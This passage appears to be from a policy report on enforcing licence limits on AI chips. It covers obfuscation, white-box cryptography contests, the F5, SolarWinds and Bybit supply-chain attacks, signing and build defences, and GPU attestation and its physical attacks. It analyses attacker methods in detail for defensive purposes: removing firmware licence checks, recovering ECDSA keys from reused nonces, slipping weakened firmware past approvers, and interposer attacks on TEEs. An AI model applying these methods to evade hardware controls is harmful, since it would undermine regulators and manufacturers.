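Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions, including indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which has become central to modern cryptography. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, iO requires that no efficient attacker can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

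Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides which of two programs the manufacturer wrote if they are the same size and always give the same output. For example, one licence check might accept a licence if its number is greater than the last one used, and another if its number is at least the last one used plus one. For whole numbers, the two rules are the same.

This definition implies that iO hides a secret about as well as any other method that produces a program of the same size. Suppose that some other method, perhaps one that nobody has invented yet, could turn a program P into an equivalent program Q that hides a certain secret well, and that we add useless instructions to P until it is as large as Q. An attacker can't distinguish the iO version of P from the iO version of Q. The iO version of Q can't reveal more than Q does, because anyone with Q could have produced it. So the iO version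 of P hides the secret about as well as Q does. If every equivalent program gives the secret away, as with the self-revealing programs, iO can't hide it either.

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate construction for general programs in 2013. It relied on a new mathematical assumption, and so did the many variants that followed. Other cryptographers broke several of these assumptions, and for some years it was unclear whether iO was possible at all. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, a paper presented at a major theory conference in 2021, gave a construction that is secure if four older assumptions hold:

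- Nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations when every equation contains a small random error.
- The same is true when only a few equations contain errors but those errors can be large.
- A standard problem remains hard in certain pairs of mathematical groups that cryptographers already use for encryption.
- There is a secure generator of random-looking bits so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

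The proof needs strong versions of these assumptions, which must hold even against attackers with considerably more time than usual. The assumptions could still be false, but cryptographers had introduced all four for other purposes and studied them for years, which makes them much safer to rely on than an assumption invented for this proof.

The difficulty now is the computation and storage that obfuscation requires. *Idea* (2015) benchmarked the 2013 candidate and found it far from practical. Ten years later, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposed a more efficient construction but still described indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in general as "far from practical". According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. That file would fill more than half the memory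 of an 80-gigabyte A100. If the circuit takes four bits of input, an owner could learn everything it does by trying all 16 possible inputs.

Suegami and Bottazzi belong to Machina iO, a research team funded by the Ethereum Foundation. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims to obfuscate programs with inputs of 64 bits or more and lists this work as 10% complete. A 64-bit input has 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, too many to list, so obfuscation could start to hide something. But a program that checks a common type of digital signature takes a 256-bit fingerprint and a signature of about 512 bits. Licensing firmware protected by iO therefore seems a long way off, and it would not solve the main problem.

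### Removing a check without understanding it

Suppose that the firmware's licence check ends with these lines:

```
if licence_is_valid(licence):
    start_computing()
else:
    halt()
```

Suppose also that the manufacturer has a perfect obfuscator and uses it on `licence_is_valid`, so that nobody can learn anything about the function except whether it returns yes or no. An owner who can modify the firmware doesn't need to know more, because he can delete the first line, or leave the function in place and start the computation regardless of the result.

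The manufacturer could also obfuscate the code that checks the licence, to make it hard to find. The owner can look for it by comparing a run with a valid licence to a run with a spent one and seeing where they diverge. If the manufacturer scatters fifty copies of the check through the firmware, the owner has to find all fifty, which may take months. But the owner only has to do this once for each firmware release, and can then use the result on every chip that runs it.

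A better defence makes the chip's useful work depend on the licence. The licence could contain a key that decrypts the part of the firmware that starts the computing cores, so that deleting the check would leave the chip unusable. This stops someone who has never had a licence. An owner who has had one and can read the chip's memory can save the decrypted code and use it again. The owner could also write replacement code, because the chip's arithmetic circuits will work for any program that operates them correctly. Writing such a program without documentation would be a large project, but a state could do it.

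Secure boot keeps the owner from editing the four lines, and would do so even if the manufacturer had published them. The protection comes from a signing key that the owner doesn't have and a boot ROM that he can't change. Cryptographers have also designed obfuscation schemes with provable guarantees that use a small secure chip, but these depend on the hardware in the same way.

Obfuscation is more relevant to an owner who leaves the signed firmware unaltered and looks for a flaw in it. One way to find a memory error is to read the code, which takes longer when the code is obfuscated. Another is fuzzing, which means sending the firmware large numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. Fuzzing can work without any understanding of the code, because an obfuscator has to preserve what the program does, including its mistakes. An owner could also discover O'Gara and colleagues'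 loosely worded licence rule without reading any code, just by inserting the same licence twice.

### Secrets in software

A payment app may contain a secret key that its user must not extract, and an AI chip without secure key storage would have to keep its attestation key in software. White-box cryptography is designed to protect such a key from someone who can read and change everything in the program. Chow and colleagues published the first designs in the early 2000s. Their method splits the calculation into small steps and replaces each step with a look-up table. It mixes the key into the tables and scrambles each table's output in a way that the next table undoes, so the key never appears openly in memory.

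Researchers broke the published designs one after another. But *White-box cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues) reports that these attacks required knowledge of how the program represented its data. In practice, an attacker could get this only through a lot of reverse engineering. Companies could therefore hope that a secret design would be harder to break than a published one.

In 2016 Joppe Bos and Wil Michiels of the chip maker NXP, with two colleagues, showed that an attacker could do without this knowledge. They adapted a method for attacking smart cards, in which the attacker measures a card's power use many times and looks for statistical traces of the key. Instead of power use, they recorded which parts of memory a program read and wrote while it encrypted known inputs. They then guessed a piece of the key, calculated what the program would do if the guess were right, and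 checked the result against the recordings.

This is fast because the attacker can test small pieces separately. A key for AES-128, a standard cipher, has 16 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values. Guessing the whole key at once would mean up to 2^128 attempts, but guessing it byte by byte takes at most

16 × 256 = 4,096.

Differential computation analysis recovered the keys from all the white-box programs then publicly available. An attacker could automate it and needed little knowledge of cryptography. Bos and Michiels did not test commercial products because, as far as they knew, no company had offered one as a public challenge.

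Smart cards resist such statistical attacks by mixing random numbers into their calculations. This works badly in software because an attacker who controls the computer can switch off the source of randomness. The random number generator inside an AI chip would be harder for the owner to reach, which is another advantage of keeping secrets in hardware.

### The WhibOx contests

Public contests have tested how long a secret key stays hidden in a program that anyone can download and try to extract it from. Designers who submit programs don't have to explain their methods. WhibOx (2019), the page for the second contest, says this format was chosen because companies had started to rely on their own secret designs after academic ones kept failing. The contests are therefore a fair test of secrecy and obfuscation together.

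| Contest | Type of program | Entries | Broken during the contest | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 94 | 28 or 29 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 | about 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 47 | almost 5 days |

*Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that 86% of the entries in the 2017 contest lasted less than a day. Attackers recorded 877 successful breaks of the 94 programs, an average of more than nine per program. The winner lasted 28 days according to the 2019 contest page, or 29 according to the organisers' results presentation (WhibOx, 2019).

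Three entries survived the 2019 contest, which was the best result for the defence, but the timetable helped. Designers could submit until 1 August, and many did so just before the deadline. The attacks ended on 21 August, so a late entry needed to last only about three weeks. Goubin and colleagues broke all three surviving entries after the contest.

A common defence splits each sensitive value into several random-looking shares, so that no single entry in a recording of the program's run reveals anything about the value. With five shares hidden among 1,000 recorded values, an attacker who tries every combination of five has to examine about 2^43 of them. If the shares combine linearly, however, the attacker can solve a system of equations instead, which takes about 2^28 steps, roughly 33,000 times fewer. Designers responded by combining the shares in more complicated ways, and the new attack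 on the 2019 winners exploited how these programs passed data from one step to the next.

The 2021 contest is closer to the problem of an attestation key, because its programs produced digital signatures. They used ECDSA, a widely used signature method that needs a fresh secret number, k, for each message. If d is the signing key, e the fingerprint of the message and n a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

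s = k⁻¹(e + r·d) mod n.

Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange this into

d = (k·s − e)·r⁻¹ mod n

and calculate the signing key. A program that can't trust any outside source of randomness has to derive k from the message, and many designers did this badly. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, describe the contest from both sides, since the paper brings together the team that broke the most programs and the team that designed the two winners.

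The attackers decided that reverse engineering 97 obfuscated programs would take too long, so they wrote automated attacks that they could run on all of them. In 60% of the programs they found two messages that shared the same k, and in 72% they could exploit some bias in how the program chose k. Some of these programs were also among the 32% that passed secret values openly to a standard arithmetic library. Much of the obfuscation was therefore irrelevant, because the attackers never read the code it hid. Automated attacks also broke one of the two winning programs, but the attackers had to reverse engineer the other before they could break it.

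WhibOx (2024) offered only $2,000 in prizes, including $600 for the best attacker. The $600 went to "kerckhoffs", a team of five people from Germany's federal office for information security and one independent researcher, which broke 46 of the 47 programs. The team had also designed the program that came second, and the rules forbade them to break their own. They were skilled professionals, but nothing suggests that they had anything like the $10 million of a RAND OC4 operation.

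In some ways, the contests were harder for designers than protecting a real product would be. Attackers received the source code, though it was often heavily obfuscated, while the owner of a chip would first have to extract the firmware. The rules also limited each program's size and running time, and a company could combine white-box methods with other defences. But a company would have to protect its key for years, and even the best contest entries lasted only weeks.

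A manufacturer could replace the hidden key often enough to stay ahead of attackers. This suits a streaming service, which can send a new app every month and block the old one. If a chip maker changed the key with each of Petrie's 18-day licences, each key would have to stay hidden for 18 days. In the 2017 contest, only the winning program lasted that long, and the next best survived for about ten days. The chip would also need a secure way to receive each new key, and an attacker who had extracted the old one could probably observe the new one as it arrived.

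### What a delay is worth

Obfuscation can still raise F, the fixed cost of developing an attack. In the earlier invented example, a firmware exploit cost $50 million to develop and $10 per chip to run. If obfuscation doubled the development cost, the average cost per chip over 100,000 chips would rise from $510 to $1,010, or from 1.7% to 3.4% of the price of a $30,000 chip. A state that wants a large cluster would readily pay this. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would pay about $100,000 per chip and would probably give up.

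The manufacturer could in theory also use obfuscation to make attackers do more work on each chip, by giving every chip a differently scrambled copy of the firmware so that an exploit written for one copy would not work on another. But the gain seems modest for the trouble involved. All the copies would share the same flaw, and an attacker could write a tool to find it in each one. The manufacturer would have to test and sign 100,000 different files, and a regulator checking attestation reports would need to know the fingerprint of every one.

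Obfuscation works mainly by using up an analyst's time, so AI systems could remove much of the delay. They might do much of the work of turning machine code back into readable source (decompiling), recognising and removing common kinds of obfuscation, and searching the result for flaws. Suppose that $40 million of the $50 million development cost pays for people to read and understand the firmware, and that AI cuts this part by nine-tenths. The exploit would then cost $14 million. The average cost per chip over 100,000 chips would fall from $510 to $150, which would hardly affect a state's decision. But an OC4 operation with a budget of $10 million could nearly afford an exploit that used to cost five times its budget.

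These proportions are guesses, and an AI system's score on a decompiling test would not be enough to replace them. Performance on short, ordinary functions is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a complete firmware image for a control processor that few outsiders have worked with. Decompiled code can look convincing and still be wrong, so someone has to check it against the original. The attacker also has to obtain the binary, understand hardware that the manufacturer hasn't documented, and make the exploit work reliably on a real chip. AI may help less with these tasks, in which case they would make up most of the remaining cost.

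The manufacturer can use the same tools before release, with considerable advantages. It has the source code, the specifications and the engineers who wrote them, so its tools don't have to decompile anything. It can also fix what they find before any owner sees the firmware. How much this helps depends on how thorough the search is. If a release contained five usable flaws and the manufacturer had a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one would remain is

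1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

With a 99% chance of finding each flaw, this falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the manufacturer finds or misses each flaw independently, but in practice a tool that misses one flaw may well miss similar ones.

The attacker gains an advantage over time, because an owner can keep a firmware file and search it for flaws with each better tool that comes out, while the manufacturer has only the tools available when it ships the release. The manufacturer can rescan its old firmware later, but this helps only if owners install the fixes. A chip sold today with a low rollback counter would have to withstand whatever tools exist at the end of its working life, and obfuscation that was hard to untangle when the chip was made may be easy to untangle by then.

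## Attacks on developers and build systems: F5, SolarWinds and Bybit

An attacker who finds the finished firmware too hard to read can attack the company that wrote it. The manufacturer's network holds the source code, engineers' notes on its flaws, the machines that build the firmware and the procedure for signing it. Rohlf expected states to try this, and other technology companies have already lost control of all of these to attackers whom governments or the victims identified as states.

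### F5 and the list of unfixed flaws

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products distribute incoming traffic among an organisation's servers and control who can log in. Senator Bill Cassidy wrote in a letter to the company that 85% of the Fortune 500 use F5.

In October 2025, F5 told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an intruder had kept long-term access to some of its systems, including the BIG-IP development environment and the engineers' knowledge management platform. The intruder had copied some of the source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 blamed a state but did not name it. TechInformed cites a Bloomberg report that US officials suspected a campaign based in China, and Cassidy's letter mentions access as early as 2023.

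The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September because of its own investigation, as CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* also reports, and F5 announced the theft on 15 October. The thief therefore had the list of flaws for at least 33 days before customers knew it had been stolen.

F5 said it had no evidence that anyone had altered its source code or the systems that build and release its software. According to F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, confirmed this in independent reviews. F5 kept both firms on for further analysis. In the same post, F5's security chief admitted that its controls had been "uneven". The reviews make tampering less likely, but reviewers can only look for traces, and an intruder with perhaps two years of access would have had time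 to remove some.

The US government reacted strongly even without evidence of tampering. On the day of the disclosure, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, a binding order to federal agencies. FOX 5 Atlanta's *‘Nation-state actor’ steals key source code; feds issue emergency warning* reports only a little over two dozen such directives since 2019. *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, quotes the directive's warning that the source code could give the thief a "technical advantage". The thief could read and run the code to find flaws that F5 did not know about, and write exploits for them. FedRAMP gave cloud providers a week to patch or otherwise protect their devices and told them to disconnect any that F5 no longer supported. Britain's National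 Cyber Security Centre saw no sign at the time that the theft had affected customers' networks.

F5 first classed one of the flaws it announced on 15 October as a way to knock a device out of service. In March 2026 it reclassified the flaw as one that let an attacker run code on the device remotely, and CISA warned that attackers were already doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). An alert from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), gives the same history. The October patch also protected against the more serious attack. In September 2026 unknown attackers exploited another BIG-IP flaw, a buffer overflow, before F5 had a fix for it, as SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* reports.

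No public evidence links the thieves or the files they stole to either attack. But the March case exposes a weakness in F5's assurance, given a week after its disclosure, that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws. A company can honestly say this and still have misjudged how serious a known flaw is, and a thief with more time to study each flaw may notice the mistake.

An attacker trying to unlock AI chips would probably gain more from the chip maker's list of unfixed flaws than from its source code. The attacker would still have to search the code for flaws, whereas an engineer's report often describes the flaw and how to trigger it. The list would therefore remove much of the fixed cost F in the formula C(n) = F + c·n.

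Continuing access is better still, because new reports keep arriving. Suppose that engineers find four usable flaws a year, that each fix takes 60 days to write and test, and that Petrie's 18-day licences then force owners to install it within another 36 days. Each flaw stays usable for 96 days, so the average number available to the intruder at any moment is

4 × 96 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.05.

If the flaws turn up at random, he has at least one about 65% of the time, without having found any himself.

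F5 also had customers who wanted its fixes, and they downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week. The owner of a restricted chip could still use even the fixed vulnerabilities on a stolen list if the chip's rollback counter were low enough to let it load older firmware.

F5 replaced the keys it uses to sign BIG-IP software at about the same time. F5's *New Features in BIG-IP Version 17.1.3* warns customers that the change may disrupt their checks on downloaded files. Replacing keys is a sensible precaution after a break-in and does not mean that the thieves had the old ones. F5's *Bug ID 2130349* (2025), opened six days before the public disclosure, records that some systems refused to import software signed before the change, though copies they had already imported kept working. F5 treated this as a fault, and its *Bug ID 2083217* lists the versions and file types that avoid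 such problems. A regulator of AI chips would welcome the refusal because it would block imports of every old flawed release at once, but an owner who had already installed one could go on using it.

### SolarWinds and the signed backdoor

Intruders got into SolarWinds' systems in 2019, and in early 2020 they placed a small program on the machines that built Orion, the company's network-monitoring software. CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated for SolarWinds, reported in January 2021 that the program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered version and put the original back afterwards, so engineers who looked at the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished product with its genuine certificate, so customers' computers accepted it.

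SolarWinds told the US securities regulator in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had broken further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of 18,000. The hidden code gave the attackers a way in, but exploring each network took skilled work, so they pursued only the victims they cared about. The United States later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

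Customers ran the altered versions for up to nine months. FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the alterations while investigating a break-in at its own network. A more patient attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The equivalent attack on a chip maker would produce weakened licensing firmware with a valid signature. It would be harder to detect than the attack on SolarWinds, where defenders could notice Orion's hidden code contacting its controllers over the internet. A weakened licence check doesn't have to contact anyone. It might accept a used licence in some rare circumstance that the attacker knows how to create. The manufacturer could ship the same file to every customer, and honest owners would never see it misbehave because they would never try to reuse a licence.

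The attacker also gets the full benefit on every chip. The 0.6% reflects how much human effort each network took, whereas loading a signed firmware file takes the owner of 100,000 chips almost no effort per chip. RAND's budget and success rate for an OC4 supply-chain attack allow a rough price. If a chip maker were as easy to reach as the average company RAND had in mind, the expected cost of a success would be

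$10 million ÷ 0.8 = $12.5 million,

or $125 per chip over 100,000 chips, about 0.4% of the assumed price of $30,000. Even if the operation failed nine times out of ten, the cost would be $1,000 per chip. A large chip maker should be harder to penetrate, and the altered code must also survive the maker's tests, but there is a lot of room in these figures.

One compromised release may be enough to defeat the limits. SolarWinds could limit the damage by warning its customers, who hurried to remove the software. If a chip maker issued a similar warning, only honest owners would act on it. The attacker would keep the compromised version, just as RTX 3060 owners could keep driver 470.05, which mistakenly removed the card's cryptocurrency mining limit in some configurations.

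### Bybit and the approval

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that released funds only when several people approved, each signing with a separate key. They prepared and viewed transfers on a website run by Safe, a wallet software company.

On 21 February 2025 the approvers signed what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The request gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and blamed North Korea. Safe said the attackers got in through the compromised machine of one of its developers, and that the investigation found no flaw in its source code or in the program that holds the funds. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that someone had altered a file on Safe's website two days before the theft. The altered file changed the request only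 when it came from Bybit's wallet. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put a clean version back.

The approvers had the authority to sign and believed they were following the rules, and nobody stole a signing key. Several people had to approve so that one would notice if another was dishonest or careless, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were approving.

A firmware release depends on similar trust. The people who authorise a signature see a screen with a version number, a list of passed tests and a fingerprint of the file. The signing device receives only the fingerprint, which in a common format is a string of 64 characters, and nobody can tell from it whether the file contains a working licence check. An intruder who controls the screen, or the server behind it, can therefore display the details of the genuine release next to the fingerprint of a weakened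 one. The intruder might gain that control by first compromising the laptop of a junior engineer at one of the chip maker's tool suppliers.

A fake request to approve a file would raise little suspicion if it arrived during a rush of real ones. F5 made over 200 custom releases for customers, in addition to its regular ones, in the week after its disclosure. A chip maker repairing an urgent flaw for several large customers would face the same pressure to approve files quickly.

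### Where firmware is different

A chip maker has some advantages that these three companies lacked. It releases security firmware less often than most companies release ordinary software, and through fewer channels, and the code that enforces a licence can be small. If it made six releases a year and two engineers spent three weeks comparing each one with the last, that would take 36 engineer-weeks a year, less than one full-time job. Nobody could check a program of Orion's size so thoroughly. Emergency fixes and special versions for particular customers would quickly add to the work, so the chip maker would have to refuse most of them.

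The attackers would also face more technical work, because inserting code into firmware requires understanding hardware that few outsiders know, and the manufacturer tests the result on real chips. The F5 comparison is weaker if there are few known flaws in the licensing code for attackers to steal details of, which is one reason to write that code in SPARK.

Bybit lost its money within minutes of the last approval, whereas several days might pass between signing firmware and publishing it, which could give the manufacturer time to discover the fraud and cancel the release. But an intruder who is still in the network can copy the signed file during that time, and a chip that checks only the signature will load it even if the manufacturer cancels the release.

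The biggest difference between these attacks and one on accelerator limits favours the attacker. Orion's users and Bybit's approvers were victims who wanted to know if something was wrong. An accelerator owner who has arranged for weakened firmware is happy to have it, and it harms the regulator and the manufacturer, who may never see his chips.

### Protecting keys, approvals and builds

The table shows how well the usual defences would have worked against the three attacks. The verdicts are based on how each attack was carried out, and assume that the company used the defence properly.

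| Defence | F5 | SolarWinds | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys in secure hardware | Protects the keys but not the code or the list of flaws | No help, since the company signed the file itself | No help, since the approvers used their own keys |
| Several independent signers | No help | Helps if each signer examines the finished file | Helps if each signer reads the request on separate equipment |
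| Reproducible builds | Would let outsiders check for tampering | Would probably have exposed the change | Would have exposed the altered web file, if anyone had compared it |
| Public log of releases | No help | Identifies the releases to check again | Helps only with a waiting period |
| Isolated build machines | Protects the build, but engineers also keep notes elsewhere | Would have made the attack much harder | Little help, since the change came after the build |
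| Vetting of staff | No sign of a disloyal employee | No sign of a disloyal employee | No help, since the developer was a victim |

A hardware security module is a device that stores a signing key and makes signatures without releasing the key. A module might have kept the thieves who broke into Nvidia in 2022 from obtaining its Windows signing keys. But a module signs any fingerprint that arrives with the right authorisation, so an attacker who obtains that authorisation can misuse the key without stealing it. The module does at least keep a record of how many signatures the company has made.

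If several people must sign, an attacker has to deceive or compromise more than one of them. In threshold signing, each signer holds a share of the key, and enough of them together produce one ordinary signature. The chip can't distinguish this signature from one made by a single holder, so a manufacturer could adopt the method for chips it has already sold, whose boot ROMs it cannot change.

How much this helps depends on how well each holder protects their share. Suppose any three of five holders can sign, and an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each one independently. The attacker then has about a 6% chance of compromising at least three. If the chance against each holder is 80%, which is closer to RAND's figures for a state exploiting an unknown flaw in an average company, the chance of compromising at least three rises to 94%. That is worse than the 80% risk with a single key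 holder, because the attacker can fail against two of the five and still succeed. If all five holders rely on one screen, as at Bybit, the attacker needs to compromise only that screen.

Reproducible builds let signers check that a release matches its source code. Normally, two builds from the same source produce slightly different files because the tools insert details such as the time. Engineers can remove these differences so that the same source always produces an identical file. A second team then builds the release on its own machines and compares fingerprints. The SolarWinds attackers inserted malicious code during the build and left the stored source code clean, so a separate build would have produced a different fingerprint. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds afterwards.

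When independent teams build the same source code and compare the results, an attacker has to alter every build in the same way to avoid detection. With three teams, a 20% chance of success against each gives the attacker a less than 1% chance overall, but an 80% chance against each gives 51%. Comparing builds can't reveal a weakness in the source code, so someone still has to read the changes. If an insider or someone using a stolen account adds a weakness to the code, every honest team will reproduce it exactly. The same happens if all the teams use a compiler that adds the weakness, a type of attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture.

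Chip makers keep their firmware source secret, so the public could not do the second build, but a government laboratory or an auditor could do it under a confidentiality agreement. If F5 had used this arrangement, a third party could have rebuilt each BIG-IP release from the period of the break-in and compared it with the copy customers received. That comparison would have been better evidence than a search for traces.

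To guard against secret releases, the manufacturer enters the fingerprint of every signed release in a public log, where anyone can see additions and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log can be arranged as a tree that combines each pair of fingerprints into a new one until a single value remains. Proving that a release is among 1,024 entries then takes ten fingerprints of 32 bytes each, 320 bytes in all, plus the log's signature on the final value. A chip could check this proof without a network connection.

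A log would have recorded the altered Orion releases like any others, because SolarWinds meant to publish them. It would be more useful against a weakened file that someone had got signed for private use. The manufacturer would see an unfamiliar entry if the file was logged, and the chip would reject the file if it came without proof of logging. The Bybit theft shows why a delay is also needed. Ethereum is a public record, so people could watch the theft almost as it happened, but nobody could reverse it. If a chip accepted new firmware only after the log had listed it for two weeks, reviewers would have time to object. The delay would also hold up urgent repairs, and the chip would need a signed statement from the log that two weeks had passed, because it has no reliable clock.

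An owner who wants to run weakened firmware will not voluntarily check it against a log, so the chip has to verify proof that the firmware is in the log before starting it. The boot ROMs of existing chips check only signatures, so the regulator would have to compare the fingerprint in each attestation report with the log before issuing a new licence. But an owner whose firmware no longer needs licences could ignore the regulator.

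The intruders at SolarWinds reached the build machines through the company's network, so isolating those machines would have made the attack harder. Build machines cannot be completely isolated, because source code and tools have to come in and finished firmware has to go out, but a company can restrict and inspect these transfers. At Safe, the attackers reached the live website through a developer's machine. If the site could have been changed only through a separate release system, compromising that machine would probably not have been enough.

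None of the three cases is known to have involved a disloyal employee, so they provide little evidence about the value of vetting. RAND expected bribery by a state to succeed more often than not, and a state that cannot get in by technical means will presumably try it. Vetting should make bribery harder, but limiting what one person can do seems more dependable. For example, an engineer is less useful to an attacker if a colleague must review each change before it goes into a release.

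### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

RAND's 2024 report also defined five security levels to match its five categories of attacker. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for the highest, Security Level 5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the resources of an OC5 operation and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

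The standard protects AI companies' models from theft and sabotage. The owner of the chips is therefore the defender and wants every check to work. But it also assumes that an attacker may have taken over the host computer, which is the position of an owner trying to escape a licence. Several of the requirements would suit a licensing scheme for that reason:

- The accelerator has secure boot, which rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature even if the attacker has full control of the host.
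- Every other program that runs on accelerators handling protected models needs a signature too. Engineers must test it first and cannot type in code interactively.
- A separate secure component holds the accelerator's keys, out of the host's reach.
- The accelerator can attest to the firmware it started with, and the company keeps checking these reports and records them in a log that reveals tampering.

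Thiergart and colleagues emphasize firmware because it implements all the other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can switch off attestation and memory isolation.

They also worry about attackers who combine approved operations to do something that no single operation would allow, such as sending a model out of the building piece by piece. One remedy is for the firmware to accept operations only in an approved order. A regulator who wanted to block large training runs would have the same problem, because a banned run can be made up entirely of permitted operations. But under the standard, the AI company approves the programs. An export-control scheme could not let a distrusted owner approve them, so the regulator would have to inspect customers' private code or give up the ordering rule.

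Signed firmware can be trusted only if its signer is secure, and the standard is less detailed on this point. It requires AI companies to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, but firmware weakened in an attack like the one on SolarWinds would carry a valid signature and pass. The standard also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, and to screen developers who work on critical components. For much of the rest, it refers to general American government guidance on supply chains. Its detailed rules for accelerators do not cover how the manufacturer stores its signing key or builds its firmware.

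Its rules for the AI companies' own staff could fill part of the gap if a chip maker adopted them. Two authorised people must take part in sensitive operations, including those involving the keys that protect models, and technical measures must prevent either from acting alone. Employees are sorted into five levels by access. The company rechecks people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. It also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their referees. In the most secure areas, two cleared people must be present at all times. A chip maker could put everyone who can approve a firmware signature or change a build machine at the highest level, though it would have to keep that group small.

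Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited. A company can ask a candidate about foreign contacts but can't check the answer against an intelligence service's files. They suggest that governments may need to share information or pass new laws. Government involvement could be awkward for a chip maker with engineers in many countries, and importing states may trust the firmware less if American officials choose who can sign it.

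The hardware requirements take years to meet because manufacturers have to add the required features before they finish a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues found that even Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, relies on a TEE in the host's main processor for memory isolation and code verification. The standard requires the accelerator itself to control both. It also requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted during a calculation.

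## Attestation and secure boot under physical attack

Blackwell relies on the host's main processor, and the owner of a restricted chip also owns the host. A regulator can check what the chip is running only through a report signed by hardware in the owner's building. Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly forged such reports, sometimes with less than $200 of equipment.

### How an Nvidia GPU attests to its firmware

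The most likely base for software limits on AI chips is Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which the company introduced with the Hopper generation. Nvidia has published only outlines of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it on an H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip. It works roughly like this:

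1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key. Nvidia issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. At power-on, a small security processor checks the signature on its own firmware and then on the firmware of the processor that manages the rest of the chip. On cards with a CEC, that separate security chip checks the first piece of firmware as well.
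3. The chip takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the firmware it loads. It mixes measurements with its fused secret to produce an attestation key, and the device key signs a certificate for this new key.
4. A verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the assurance, requests a report. The chip returns 64 measurement records and details of its firmware and driver versions, signed with the attestation key.
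5. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
6. Nvidia publishes signed lists of the correct measurements for each version. The verifier compares the report with the matching list and rejects the chip if any measurement differs.

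These steps cover only the GPU. Its programs and data come from the host, so Nvidia's design also requires a TEE in the host's main processor. This TEE is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The driver that configures the GPU runs inside the virtual machine and negotiates the keys that protect traffic between the two processors. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection too.

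*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement on the newer generation, where an outside party checks both an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU. Blackwell servers can also encrypt the links between GPUs. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested could not combine several GPUs in the protected mode, which a large training run would need to do.

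An owner can leave the protected mode off. A limit on use would therefore have to apply in both modes, or the firmware would have to refuse to compute while protected mode is off.

Even in the protected mode, the host can reach some of the GPU's registers. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space, and 1,042 returned non-zero values. Nvidia has not published what they all do. They may well be harmless, but outsiders can't assume so after Operation Triangulation, in which attackers used undocumented hardware registers to bypass memory protection on iPhones.

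### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik, disclosed an attack on the host processor's side of this arrangement. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, and recorded the encrypted data passing through it (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). An attacker has to control the server's operating system and be able to open the case, and the owner of an AI cluster can do both. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, although earlier work had put the price at around $170,000.

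The attack exploits the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who cannot decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats. The researchers worked out an Intel processor's secret signing key by watching for repetitions while it produced a single signature.

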